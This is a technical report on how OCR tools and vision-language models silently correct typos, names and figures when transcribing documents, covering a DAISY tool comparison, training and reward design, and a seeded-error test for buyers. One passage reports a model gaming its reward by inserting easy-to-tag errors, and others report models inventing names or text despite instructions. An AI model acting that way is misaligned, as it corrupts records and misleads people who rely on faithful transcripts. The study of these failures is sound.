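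Four changes by Gemini remained after the checks. It corrected two mistakes in the report, changing "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come". It also respelled the Mi'kmaq place name "Mi'kmag'ki" and changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac".

DAISY's original prompt gave detailed instructions about structure, footnotes and tables but didn't include an instruction to copy the words exactly. The new prompt included one near the top and another in its description of the output, along with the rule "Fidelity to the source always outranks readability." It prohibited correcting spelling, grammar, punctuation or word choice, even where the text was clearly wrong, as well as using synonyms or altering names. It allowed Gemini only to remove page headers and page numbers, rejoin hyphenated words and add structural markup.

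DAISY ran the new prompt five times. One run had no changes, three had one and one had two. "Came" became "come" in two runs, and "provided" became "provide" in another. The other two changes were to Mi'kmaq names. In one run, "We'kopekwitk" became "We'rekopekwitk", perhaps because "We're" is so common in English. The surname "Mae" stayed the same in every run.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because DAISY reports only one run with the original prompt and its results show that runs can differ considerably. It also wrongly concludes that the new prompt left all names and places intact, when both of the altered Mi'kmaq words are place names. These place names matter in an official report on events in the region, and a reader who doesn't know the language is unlikely to notice the change.

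The figure of four changes in 70,000 words also makes Gemini's result look better than it is, because Gemini could correct only the mistakes in the report. DAISY identifies four typos that at least one tool corrected: "theme", "came", "provided", and "that" where the writer meant "than". With the original prompt, Gemini corrected two of the four. Over five runs with the new prompt, it made three of 20 possible corrections. A fall from 50% to 15% is a large improvement, though the numbers are tiny and the report may contain typos that no tool corrected. The result agrees with the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a warning about typos reduced the extra errors on altered pages but did not eliminate them.

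### The other tools in the test

DAISY ran the same report through several other tools and repeated the runs wherever the output might vary. Together, the runs come to roughly 30 readings of a 70,000-word sample, which presumably explains the two million words in the title. The study refers to nine tools, but its results cover eight, because Gemini appears twice. Leaving aside Acrobat, which supplied the reference, they did as follows:

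| Tool | Runs | Errors confirmed against the page | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14, set to English | 1 | 7 | "Résumé" became "Resume" |
| ABBYY FineReader 14, with French added | 1 | 1 | "Utøya" became "Utoya" |
| MuPDF | 1 | Same faults as the text layer | "COVID" became "COvID" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | 1 | 4 | "Mae" became "Mac" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, told to copy exactly | 5 | 0 to 2 a run | "came" became "come" |
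| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | About 8 to 12 a run | "disserved" became "dissolved" |
| Marker | 7 | The same 7 rewrites every run, plus misreadings in some | "denturist" became "dentist" |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | About 7 to 9 a run | "Portapique" became "Portuguese" |
| Equalify Reflow | 5 | 1 corrected typo, about 260 altered quotation marks and 0 to 3 other changes a run | "firehall" became "firehouse" |

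FineReader, the only traditional OCR program in the test, kept every typo. Most of its mistakes were missing accents in French words, because DAISY had set it to recognize only English. Adding French fixed all of these, so a specification should list the document's languages.

DAISY's results table describes PaddleOCR as having no language model, but the study's text shows that this is a mistake. The version tested was PaddleOCR-VL 1.5, which uses a language model to write out what it reads. A buyer who relied on the table might conclude that systems without language models also turn "disserved" into "dissolved". The study found no evidence of that, but it tested only one traditional program.

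The worst single error was Mistral's changing "Portapique", the name of the community where the shootings began, to "Portuguese" three to five times in every run. A careful reader would probably question a mention of the Portuguese in rural Nova Scotia, but a relative or journalist searching the converted report for "Portapique" would miss those passages without knowing they existed.

Marker's changes are harder to spot. It changed "denturist", someone who makes and fits dentures, to "dentist", and the name "Michaella" to "Michaela", as in the invented school register. It made the same seven rewrites in all seven runs, including those at its fastest and most accurate settings. Using a more accurate setting didn't prevent the changes, and comparing two runs wouldn't reveal them.

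Equalify Reflow, by contrast, made different changes nearly every time. It extracts the text with other software, then has Claude edit each page against its image. In one run, it wrote that a woman had been hearing about the shootings, where the report has "had been reading about the shootings". That difference could matter in an inquiry that reconstructs who knew what and when. Another run changed Highway 4 to Highway 2, and a third replaced a dash with the verb "frames". Equalify designed the tool to produce clean, readable text, which may explain some of these changes.

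Reflow also changed double quotation marks to single ones throughout the report. DAISY fairly points out that many readers won't mind. A library that doesn't mind can add this change to its table of permitted changes. Otherwise, under the ban on unlisted changes, these would count as about 260 breaches in every run, and the supplier could reasonably complain that nobody had told it.

The comparison between tools isn't entirely fair, because DAISY describes giving the instruction to copy exactly only to Gemini. Before that instruction, Gemini made four changes, still fewer than Marker or Mistral, but nobody knows how the others would have done with a similar prompt. Some products may not let customers add one. Before buying such a product, it makes sense to ask the supplier what instructions its language model receives and whether they forbid corrections.

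The test also provides little evidence about numbers, because DAISY excluded tables and paragraphs under 100 characters, where most of the figures in an invoice or laboratory report would be. Its findings apply best to long passages of clean modern prose, and an accounts department can't assume that the same instruction would prevent changes to a column of prices.

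## Training models to copy what is on the page

Telling Gemini to copy exactly reduced its changes to the Nova Scotia report but didn't eliminate them. Developers have stronger tools, because they choose the examples a model is trained on and which answers are rewarded. They have had measurable success in training models to flag unreadable text. There is much less evidence that training can make a model copy a legible but improbable word, such as "Recieved".

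Lee and colleagues distinguish between inventing a digit under a coffee stain, which fills a gap in the evidence, and correcting a clear "Recieved", which overrides evidence the model has. Training against the first failure may do nothing to prevent the second. Learning to write "illegible" where a stain hides the text does not teach a model how to handle clear misspellings, which it should copy without any sign of doubt.

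### What the labels teach

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They give the model a page image and a transcript, called the label, and adjust the model's parameters to make that transcript more probable. If the page has "Recieved" and the label has "Received", the example trains the model to correct errors, whether or not anyone intended it.

People who type labels often correct mistakes, as in the transcripts of children's writing that Gold and colleagues described. Labels taken from a PDF's text layer can instead introduce mistakes. For example, the text layer of the Nova Scotia report would teach a model to write "COvID-19".

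Many developers now have another model write the labels, which is much cheaper. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 267,962 pages from more than 100,000 PDFs that GPT-4.1 had labeled. If GPT-4.1 corrected misspellings on those pages, olmOCR 2 learned from the corrections. That might help explain why it restored nearly 3% of the scrambled words in FaithC4, but Poznanski and colleagues don't report how often the labels differ from the pages, so the link is a guess.

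Whether a new model learns to correct errors depends on how consistently the labelling model corrects them. Suppose the labelling model corrects one "recieved" in five, at random. A model trained on its labels would learn to give "received" a probability of about 0.2, and if it always picks the most probable text, it would copy the misspelling every time. But if the labelling model always corrects "recieved", the new model will learn to do the same. Consistent correction seems more likely in practice, since the converter Marker made the same seven rewrites in all seven of its runs on the Nova Scotia report.

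Missing training examples can also cause errors. A bug in the software that loaded olmOCR's training data skipped every blank page, and the resulting model invented text when given one. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its benchmark score didn't change, so a developer who looked only at the score would have missed the problem.

A training set for exact copying therefore needs examples of several situations:

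| On the page | Label | What the example teaches |
|---|---|---|
| A clear "Received" | Received | Ordinary reading |
| A clear "Recieved" | Recieved | Copying an improbable word |
| "Rec", then an ink blot | Rec[illegible] | Admitting that text is unreadable |
| Nothing | Nothing | Leaving a blank page blank |

For the second row, developers can use documents whose transcribers kept the errors, such as essays by language learners. They can also insert errors themselves and use the altered text as the label, as Lee and colleagues did to build FaithC4. These labels are exact and take almost no effort to produce, but artificial typos may not resemble the ones people make.

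The training set also needs plenty of correctly spelled words, because training on misspellings raises their prior probability. If half the words were misspelled, the model might start reading a smudged "Received" as "Recieved".

The direct evidence on training with inserted errors is not encouraging. As one of several remedies, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama fine-tuned three VLMs on 3,000 false and true handwritten equations, labelled with the symbols as written. They wanted to reach the point where there was no longer firm evidence that a model turned false equations into true ones at least twice as often as its ordinary digit confusions would predict. No remedy achieved this for more than one model without making it less accurate.

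The models could copy false equations. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama supplied the same equations as typed text, the models repaired at most 0.7% of them. The problem arose when the models had to read the digits from an image. Vesalainen and colleagues saw a similar problem with old books. A Qwen model still changed "Antient" to "Ancient" after training on lines that kept the old spellings. Both training sets were far smaller than olmOCR 2's, so larger ones might work better.

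Another approach changes how much each character counts in training. The first time a character appears on a page, the model usually has to read it from the image, but it can predict later appearances partly from the text it has already written. *HisDoc-OCR*, a paper on historical Chinese documents, gives first appearances extra weight so that the model practices relying on the image. This could help with a rare name on its first appearance, but perhaps less when the name is repeated.

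### One digit among 3,500 characters

After fine-tuning, many developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes several transcripts of the same page, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule, or reward, determines how much an error matters.

Suppose a page has 3,500 characters. If the reward for a transcript is 100 minus its character error rate in percent, one wrong digit lowers the reward by 0.03 points. If the reward is instead the percentage of ten pass-or-fail tests it passes, and one test checks for the string containing that digit, the same error lowers the reward by 10 points.

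A difference of 0.03 points isn't always negligible, because a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares transcripts of the same page with each other. It converts each reward r into an "advantage":

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the transcripts differ only in that digit, both rewards produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. But transcripts of a full page usually differ in other ways too. In the following group of four, two also omit a 70-character line. One of the ten tests covers the digit and another covers the line.

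| Transcript | Character-error reward | Advantage | Ten-test reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 1.01 | 100 | 1.41 |
| Wrong digit | 99.97 | 0.99 | 90 | 0 |
| Missing line | 98 | −0.99 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong digit and missing line | 97.97 | −1.01 | 80 | −1.41 |

Under the character-error reward, the transcript with the wrong digit is reinforced almost as strongly as the exact one, because the missing line accounts for nearly all the variation in reward. When the reward comes from the tests instead, the wrong digit matters as much as the missing line.

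This works only if a test covers the digit. Ten tests of 30 characters each would cover less than 9% of the page, and an error anywhere else wouldn't lower the model's score. A developer who cares about amounts and names should therefore write tests for them. A transcript containing both "45.00" and "54.00" would pass a test that only checks for "45.00", so a second test could require that "54.00" doesn't appear.

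### olmOCR 2's unit tests

Poznanski and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, used pass-or-fail rewards to train olmOCR 2. They call them unit tests, a programmer's term for small automatic checks. People had needed hours to write and verify the tests for an earlier benchmark by hand, so the researchers automated the work:

1. They chose pages with difficult content from real PDFs, such as mathematics papers.
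2. Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the layout of each page and wrote a similar page in HTML, the code used for web pages. It then compared an image of its version with the original and refined the code.
3. A program used the HTML to create tests. One might check that the page header is absent from the transcript, another that a table cell has the right neighbours, and another that a formula looks right when displayed.
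4. The model wrote 28 transcripts of each new page image. The main reward was the share of tests a transcript passed, with small additional rewards for ending properly and for giving details such as the page's language.

This produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page. At roughly 12 cents a page, the whole set cost about $260. Poznanski and colleagues trained six versions of the model with different random seeds and averaged their parameters.

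They prefer tests to edit distance, the count of changes used to calculate the character error rate, because edit distance can penalise harmless differences. For example, a caption may reasonably come before or after the paragraph beside it, and two pieces of code can display the same formula. Edit distance penalises at least one version in each case, but a well-designed test accepts both.

The new training raised the model's score on their benchmark from 78.5 to 82.4. Its score rose from 72.9 to 84.9 for tables, but only from 81.2 to 81.9 for long passages of tiny print. The researchers introduced the generated pages, the reinforcement learning and the averaging together, so these figures don't show how much the tests contributed. They also didn't train a comparison model with edit distance as the reward.

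None of olmOCR 2's test types specifically checks whether a model copies source errors. A test for an exact phrase would do so only if the phrase included a misspelling. Claude makes this less likely because it may correct misspellings when it writes the HTML. If the original page has "Recieved" and Claude writes "Received", both the new image and its tests will contain the correct spelling. Poznanski and colleagues rightly point out that Claude's reading errors don't produce wrong tests, but this one removes the misspelling from the training set, so the model isn't trained to copy it.

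This would be easy to fix. After Claude finishes the HTML, a program could change a few words and numbers, render the page image from the altered HTML, and add a test for each change. Some pages would then have totals that don't add up, and the model would earn credit for copying them unchanged. Poznanski and colleagues don't describe such a step.

### When a guess should cost more than a blank

Rewarding only accuracy encourages guessing. If a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, a model loses nothing by guessing a digit it can't see. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, blame this kind of training when models write fluent but wrong text on degraded pages without warning the reader.

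Suppose instead that a model gets +1 for a right word, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for tagging the word as uncertain. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering without a tag is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

The expected score for answering is positive when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than 2/3, so the model should tag the word when p is lower. If a stain completely hides a digit and all ten possibilities are equally likely, answering has an expected score of −1.7. If only the last letter of "peanut butter" is hidden, p may be 0.99 and the expected score 0.97, so the model should finish the word.

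With a penalty of c for a wrong word, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least c/(1 + c), which is 90% for a penalty of 9 and 99% for a penalty of 99. A developer could use a small penalty for ordinary words and a large one for doses and account numbers.

The rule doesn't help with a clearly printed "Recieved" if the model is confident that the page says "Received". Suppose it gives "Received" a 90% chance of being right. It writes the word without a tag, for an expected score of 0.7, but scores −2. Repeated penalties should teach it to rely on the printed letters, as long as the training pages include misspellings and the labels preserve them. If someone has corrected the spelling in the labels, the model gets +1 for writing "Received" and becomes even more confident.

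### Hidden digits on cards, invoices and prescriptions

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to flag unreadable characters. Their test, KIE-HVQA, consists of questions about damaged images of documents such as identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. In one example, the second digit of a carbohydrate figure on a food label is hidden. A Qwen model answers "54.1g", while the trained model gives the 5, marks the next digit as hidden, and continues with ".1g".

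The researchers divided characters into three classes. The model should copy clear characters, copy partly hidden ones that a person could still recognise but mark them as damaged, and leave a space for characters that nobody could recognise. If a blot covers the "ti" in "Beautiful" and part of the "e", the final answer should keep the "e" and leave a gap for the "ti".

To decide which characters were visible in one part of the test, He and colleagues cropped each damaged character and showed it to GPT-4o and a large Qwen model. A human expert settled any disagreement between the models. Cropping was a good choice because it stopped the models from guessing a character from its neighbours. But nobody checked for cases where both models made the same mistake.

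The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on worked examples of how to examine damaged text, written by GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it further using GRPO, with a reward based on three comparisons with the correct answer, covering the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text.

A model that marked everything as unclear would score poorly on the clear characters. The reward formula also includes a penalty based on counts of certain elements in the answer, which presumably lowers the score when the model marks too many or too few characters. The paper's pseudocode leaves this penalty out, so we can't be certain how the final version worked.

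| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Trained model, first stage only | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Trained model, both stages | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The trained model leads GPT-4o by about 28 points. He and colleagues describe this as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy", but the figures measure how closely strings match, so a score of 58.1 doesn't mean that 58% of the answers contained no invented text. GPT-4o can certainly read more than 23% of clear characters. It probably lost many points because it didn't sort characters the way the test required, which the trained model had practised. The reinforcement learning also used material from WildReceipt, a collection of receipts that supplied part of the test.

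A comparison within the study is more convincing. When the researchers rewarded only the clear characters, the score for unclear ones fell from 61.3 to 44.2, and when they rewarded only the final text, it fell to 54.1. A model apparently learns to handle unclear characters better when the reward covers them directly. The training barely changed scores on three standard tests of reading and answering questions about text, which moved by at most two points from about 180.

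KIE-HVQA hides or blurs characters but doesn't replace them with different ones, and its correct answers mark or omit the characters that became unreadable. It therefore measures whether a model recognises when characters can't be read. It doesn't test whether the model would copy a clearly printed 45.00 that disagrees with the rest of an invoice.

### Tagging doubtful words

Guan and colleagues use a different definition of doubt. Their model writes a complete transcript and puts tags around any passage it classifies as unreliable. It doesn't need to tag a blurred word that it can infer correctly from context. For each tagged passage, a person checking the transcript gets the model's best guess and a warning that it may be wrong.

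*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Paper Notes' summary of the work, describes the training. The researchers ran an untrained version of the model on degraded pages, compared its output with the correct text, and placed tags around its mistakes. They fine-tuned the model on these tagged transcripts, mixed with exact ones to protect its accuracy, and then applied GRPO. Without the fine-tuning, the model almost never learned to use the tags.

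The reward for each transcript was

R = (1 − e) + 0.9 × e × F

Here e is the error rate, and F measures how well the tags match the errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. F combines precision (the share of tagged text that is wrong) and recall (the share of errors that are tagged), with more weight on precision. If the transcript is much too long or too short, the second term is halved, which discourages the model from skipping difficult passages.

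Because the reward depends partly on precision, tagging every word earns a lower reward than tagging accurately. Suppose 16% of the words are wrong and the model tags every word. Its recall is perfect, but its precision is 0.16, so F is about 0.19 and the reward is 0.87. The reward would be 0.84 with no tags, and about 0.95 with tags as good as the finished model's.

The factor of 0.9 also keeps the model from raising its score by introducing errors that are easy to tag. If the factor were 1, a transcript full of mistakes would earn a perfect score as long as every mistake had a tag. Paper Notes reports that the model did introduce such errors when the researchers set the factor to 1. The tags' F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) improved to 0.811, but the accuracy of the text dropped from 0.839 to 0.767.

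On Blur-OCR, a test made from degraded images of Project Gutenberg books, the finished model's tags had an F1 score of 0.685. Paper Notes gives these word-level results:

| System | F1 for tags | Accuracy of the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagging words with high uncertainty in its probabilities | 0.410 | 0.840 |
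| Five models compared with each other | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The fairest comparison is with the other version of Qwen, because both start from the same model. Training greatly improved the tags and barely reduced accuracy. The general-purpose models in the table are old, and newer ones may tag better.

The finished model's recall was 0.62, which together with the F1 score implies a precision of about 0.77. On a badly degraded page of 1,000 words with 160 errors, it would tag roughly 100 of the errors, miss about 60, and wrongly tag about 30 correct words. A person who checked only the tagged words would remove most of the errors but couldn't assume the rest of the page was exact.

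In principle, this method could also deal with silent correction. When a model writes "Received" for a clearly printed "Recieved", its output differs from the printed text, so the first stage would tag the word. With enough examples, the model might learn to tag its own corrections or stop making them. But Blur-OCR degrades the images without altering the words, so its results don't show whether either would happen. A developer trying this would need to add examples with inserted errors, and should use a separate tag for words that are printed clearly but look wrong. Otherwise a reader couldn't tell a faithfully copied typo from a guess at a smudged word.

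A model's internal state may also contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its output. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect these signs when models answered questions about text in pictures and videos. The probes' predictions of whether the model should decline to answer were correct about 82.5% of the time on average. These probes, too, are meant to detect answers that are likely to be wrong, so they may miss a typo that the model corrects confidently.

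### Changing how a trained model reads

Some methods change a model's calculations as it writes, without changing its parameters. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, address the case in which a model recognises a passage and starts "reciting" it instead of reading the page. They built a set of test texts, GlitchText, and found that models relied less on the image as their output grew longer. PAR, short for Positional Perturbation and Attention Recycling, has two parts.

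The first part disrupts the model's information about token positions. Many language models encode each token's position by rotating groups of numbers through angles that depend on it, a scheme called rotary positional embedding. The difference between two tokens' angles indicates how far apart they are. PAR adds structured noise to these angles. Yao and colleagues don't explain the effect in detail in their abstract, but a memorised passage depends on tokens following each other in a fixed order, so blurring their positions presumably makes the passage harder to reproduce.

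The second part redirects the model's attention towards the image:

1. PAR looks for signs that the language prior has become overconfident.
2. It takes some of the attention away from its current targets.
3. It gives that attention to the important regions of the image.

In a hypothetical example, a model writing the end of "Recieved" gives 90% of its attention to the text so far and 10% to the image. Moving 30 percentage points from the text to the image would raise the image's share to 40%. This can help when the letters are clear, because it gives more influence to evidence the model already has. It can't recover a digit under a blot, and it doesn't make the model report that the digit is missing.

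Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduced the character error rate by 12%, most of all on long texts, without hurting performance on standard tests. If the 12% is relative, as the wording suggests, a page of 3,500 characters with a 5% error rate would go from 175 wrong characters to 154. That is useful for a method that needs no training, but it leaves most of the errors. An overall error rate also doesn't show how many of the page's own misspellings the model preserved.

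*When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) takes a related approach to text in photographs, including strings that don't form words. It found that model layers with more attention on the text in the image are less likely to produce plausible but wrong readings. Its correction method, which also needs no retraining, includes a search for likely text regions. Karamolegkou and colleagues had less consistent results when they tried to strengthen the image's influence.

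PAR also requires access to a model's internal calculations. A developer running an open model can change these, but a customer using a commercial service normally can't and has to rely on the supplier to apply PAR.

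## Testing a system for silent correction

A buyer can find out how often a reading system corrects mistakes by giving it pages with known mistakes and counting how many remain in its output. An office can build this seeded-error test from about a hundred of its own pages. The usual accuracy scores can't replace the test, because a model can score well and still correct mistakes. In a July 2026 study of Uruguayan archives, the model with the lowest median error rate corrected a misspelling even though it was instructed to preserve the original spelling.

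### What an average error rate leaves out

Clean test pages contain nothing to correct, so they can't show whether a model rewrites text, as Lee and colleagues point out. A system that corrects every misspelling can score as well on them as one that copies every misspelling.

Even when a page contains something a model might change, the change barely affects the score. Turning the surname "Pereira" into "Ferreira" takes two edits. On a page of 2,000 characters, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the CER, while leaving out twenty commas adds 1 point.

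Scoring scripts that simplify both texts before comparing them can hide a change. *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, converts everything to lower case, and the normalized scores in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) also ignore punctuation. If a script deletes punctuation, 4.50 and 450 become identical. *GutenOCR* (2026) applies a standard Unicode conversion called NFKC, which turns the old long s into a modern s and superscript digits into ordinary ones, so 10² matches 102.

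*mu-bench* (2026), a test of speech recognition, uses a language model to rewrite each transcript to follow the reference text's conventions before scoring, and acknowledges that this can hide a real error. A buyer can check any scoring script in a minute by giving it "4.50" as the reference and "450" as the transcript. If the script reports no error, it isn't suitable for invoices.

The reference text may be wrong too. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) had no human transcripts for most of its 315 test pages, so it used references written by a Gemini model. It warns that its scores measure agreement with that model, not fidelity to the page. Published transcripts can also differ from the page. *CHURRO* (2025), which presents a model for historical documents, found that some of the editions it collected had modernised spelling,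 punctuation and capitals. It chose exact transcription as its standard, but used a vision-language model to suggest corrections where existing transcripts had many errors.

### Seventeen systems on a dictatorship's files

The Berrutti archive contains more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports from the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use it to work out what happened to people. *When Low CER is Not Enough* tests 17 systems on 175 of its pages. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers used only systems they could run on their own computers, which excluded commercial services. Their scoring counted errors in capitals, accents and punctuation.

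This table shows eight of the 18 results (the researchers ran Qwen 3.6 with and without its reasoning mode):

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General-purpose VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General-purpose VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialized VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialized VLM | 4.19% | 9.38% | 11.82% |
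| docTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | OCR-specialized VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |
| EasyOCR | Traditional OCR | 20.70% | 25.41% | 62.28% |

The paper's conclusion that VLMs consistently beat traditional OCR is too strong. Qwen's reasoning mode made far fewer errors than docTR on a typical page, but its mean CER was higher because it failed badly on a few pages. A buyer should therefore ask for the median CER and the share of pages where the model failed, as well as the mean.

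The researchers then read the transcripts and found four kinds of failure. Some models left out large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same text, often at a long row of dots. Both failures raise the error rate, so they show up in the usual scores.

The second kind was correcting the writer's spelling. Qwen's reasoning mode fixed "avejas" but kept "permamentes", so a test with one misspelling could have classified it as either correcting errors or copying them. Surya corrected less than the other VLMs but often read unclear Spanish words as English ones. The researchers suggest that a stronger bias toward English might explain both.

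Models also added text. The prompt included an instruction to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable, but most models wrote plausible words for a patch of film with no readable text, and different models wrote different words. Some added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. In an archive like this one, an investigator could pursue someone because of an added name.

Finally, models replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another. Most of the original words were clearly legible. The altered sentences read well, and the changes added little to the error rate.

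The researchers give examples of these failures but don't count them, so the study can't show which system alters names least. They recommend marking important items such as names, dates and identifiers in advance and scoring those directly.

*Judge a Book by its Cover* (2025) uses a language model to sort every difference from the reference into seven types. It counts wrong names and numbers as major errors, which improves on a plain average. But it counts small spelling differences that don't affect the meaning as minor, so silently correcting "Recieved" would barely affect the score.

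### How to run the test

A seeded-error test scores important items directly, as the Uruguayan study recommends, but the tester puts many of them there. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Draw about 100 pages at random from the real workload.** Include the bad scans, because image quality affects the result. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama made their handwritten equations look like poor scans, seven of ten models still met their standard for repairing false equations, compared with nine on clean images.
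2. **Insert about three items on each page.** If the original file exists, edit it, print it and scan it on the usual machine. If only a scan exists, copy characters from elsewhere on the same page, so that the ink and typeface match. Keep an unaltered version of every page for comparison.
3. **Check the reference against the final image by eye.** The DAISY Consortium found most of the apparent errors in its test were in its reference. Two people who don't know where the seeded items are should also transcribe those lines, and the tester should drop any item that neither can read.
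4. **Run each system at least three times with the settings it will have in use.** That includes the prompt, the resolution and any later clean-up of the text.
5. **Give every seeded item one of four outcomes.** It is preserved if the transcript has the printed form, corrected if the transcript has a likely intended form instead, and misread if it has anything else or nothing. It is flagged if the system keeps the printed form and marks it as doubtful.
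6. **Score the untouched text separately,** on both versions of each page. In FaithC4, misspellings caused errors in the words around them.

The items should cover whatever would do most harm in that office. For example:

| Kind of item | Original text | Seeded text | Counts as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | delivered | delievered | delivered |
| Odd name | Michaela | Michaella | Michaela |
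| Wrong total | 12 @ 4.50, total 54.00 | 12 @ 4.50, total 45.00 | Any change that makes the line add up |
| Improbable dose | levothyroxine 100 micrograms | levothyroxine 100 mg | levothyroxine 100 micrograms |

A model may treat a correct but unusual spelling, such as the name "Michaella", as a mistake. Testers should list the possible corrections for each planted error before running the test, because a model could fix an invoice line that doesn't add up by changing either the quantity or the price. They should also keep pages with planted errors out of live records, where a pharmacist might act on a wrong dose.

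People can usually read well-made seeded items correctly. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama each transcribed 60 false equations without knowing which were false. One read 53 as written and the other 57, and none of their mistakes turned a false equation into a true one.

Repeated runs matter because a model may correct an error in one run and copy it in another. On a calculus quiz, a student wrote 3 + 2 = 6. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe the page three times without telling it to leave errors alone. The model kept the 6 twice and changed the sum to 3 + 2 = 5 the third time. Someone who ran the test once would probably have concluded that the model copied the error.

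Some apparent corrections are lucky misreadings. In one of Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's tests, GLM-4.6V-Flash turned false equations into true ones in 1.8% of its readings, but that was 31 times as often as expected from its usual digit confusions. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 10.4%, or 12 times the expected rate. The ratio can help a researcher understand why a model changes digits, but a buyer should care more about the plain rate, because the error in the original document is lost whether the model corrected it or misread it.

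A simple program can do most of the scoring if it checks the right place on the page, since "delivered" may also appear elsewhere. If a person or a model does the scoring instead, the buyer should test the scorer as well. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) planted 16 errors in legal multiple-choice questions to test two judges. One judge rated all 16 as serious, and the other rated only three as serious.

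### Two systems with the same error rate

In an invented example, an office tests two systems on 100 pages of 2,000 characters each, with 300 seeded items. Every corrected or misread item adds two wrong characters, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Items preserved | 276 | 210 |
| Items flagged | 15 | 0 |
| Items corrected | 3 | 84 |
| Items misread | 6 | 6 |
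| **Share of items with the printed form kept** | **97%** | **70%** |
| Wrong characters in seeded items | 18 | 180 |
| Wrong characters in untouched text | 982 | 820 |
| **CER for all the text** | **0.50%** | **0.50%** |

Both systems got 1,000 of the 200,000 characters wrong, so they have the same CER. But B silently corrected 28 times as many items as A. B also made fewer errors in the untouched text, so an office that tested only ordinary pages would probably have chosen B.

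For a searchable archive, that might be the right choice. An accounts department should first look at the results for each kind of item. If there were 75 of each kind, B's 84 corrections might consist of 52 typos, 20 names, nine totals and three doses. Nine of 75 is 12%, so about one in eight wrong totals would look right when it reached the accounts.

### How many items are enough

Suppose a system corrects none of the 300 items. Its true correction rate might still be above zero, because it could have been lucky. If the true rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no corrections is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

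p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system's true rate of silent correction were more than about 1%, a test of 300 items would show at least one correction more than 95% of the time. When such a test shows none, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate. With no corrections, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so 30 items give a bound of about 10%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 items.

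Each silent correction found in a test raises the upper bound on the system's rate of silent correction. The bound is about 1.6% for one correction in 300 and about 2.6% for System A's three. A buyer can learn almost nothing from a very small test. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* also included six harmless edits, and one judge wrongly rated one of them as serious. The 95% interval for that judge's false-alarm rate reaches 56%.

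The same arithmetic applies to each kind of item. If System A corrected none of the 75 wrong totals, the upper bound for totals is 4%, not 1%. An office that receives 1,000 invoices with wrong totals in a year could then have up to 40 of them silently corrected. If that is too many, the office would need to plant more wrong totals in the test.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Running 300 items three times doesn't make 900 independent items, because a system that copies a typo once will probably copy it again. Planting "delievered" on 50 pages doesn't make 50 independent items either. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had 900 readings of false equations from each model, but calculated their margins of error by resampling the 105 people whose handwriting they had used, since one person's unusual 7 can affect several equations. The resulting margins were wide. They advise using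 their test to decide whether a model repairs equations more often than chance would predict, not to rank models by how much more often they do so.

### Planted mistakes and natural ones

A seeded-error test measures how a system handles mistakes the tester inserted, which may not resemble the ones that clerks and doctors make. This is a reasonable concern because tests with scrambled words and tests with lightly misspelled signs gave opposite results on whether models correct long words more often than short ones.

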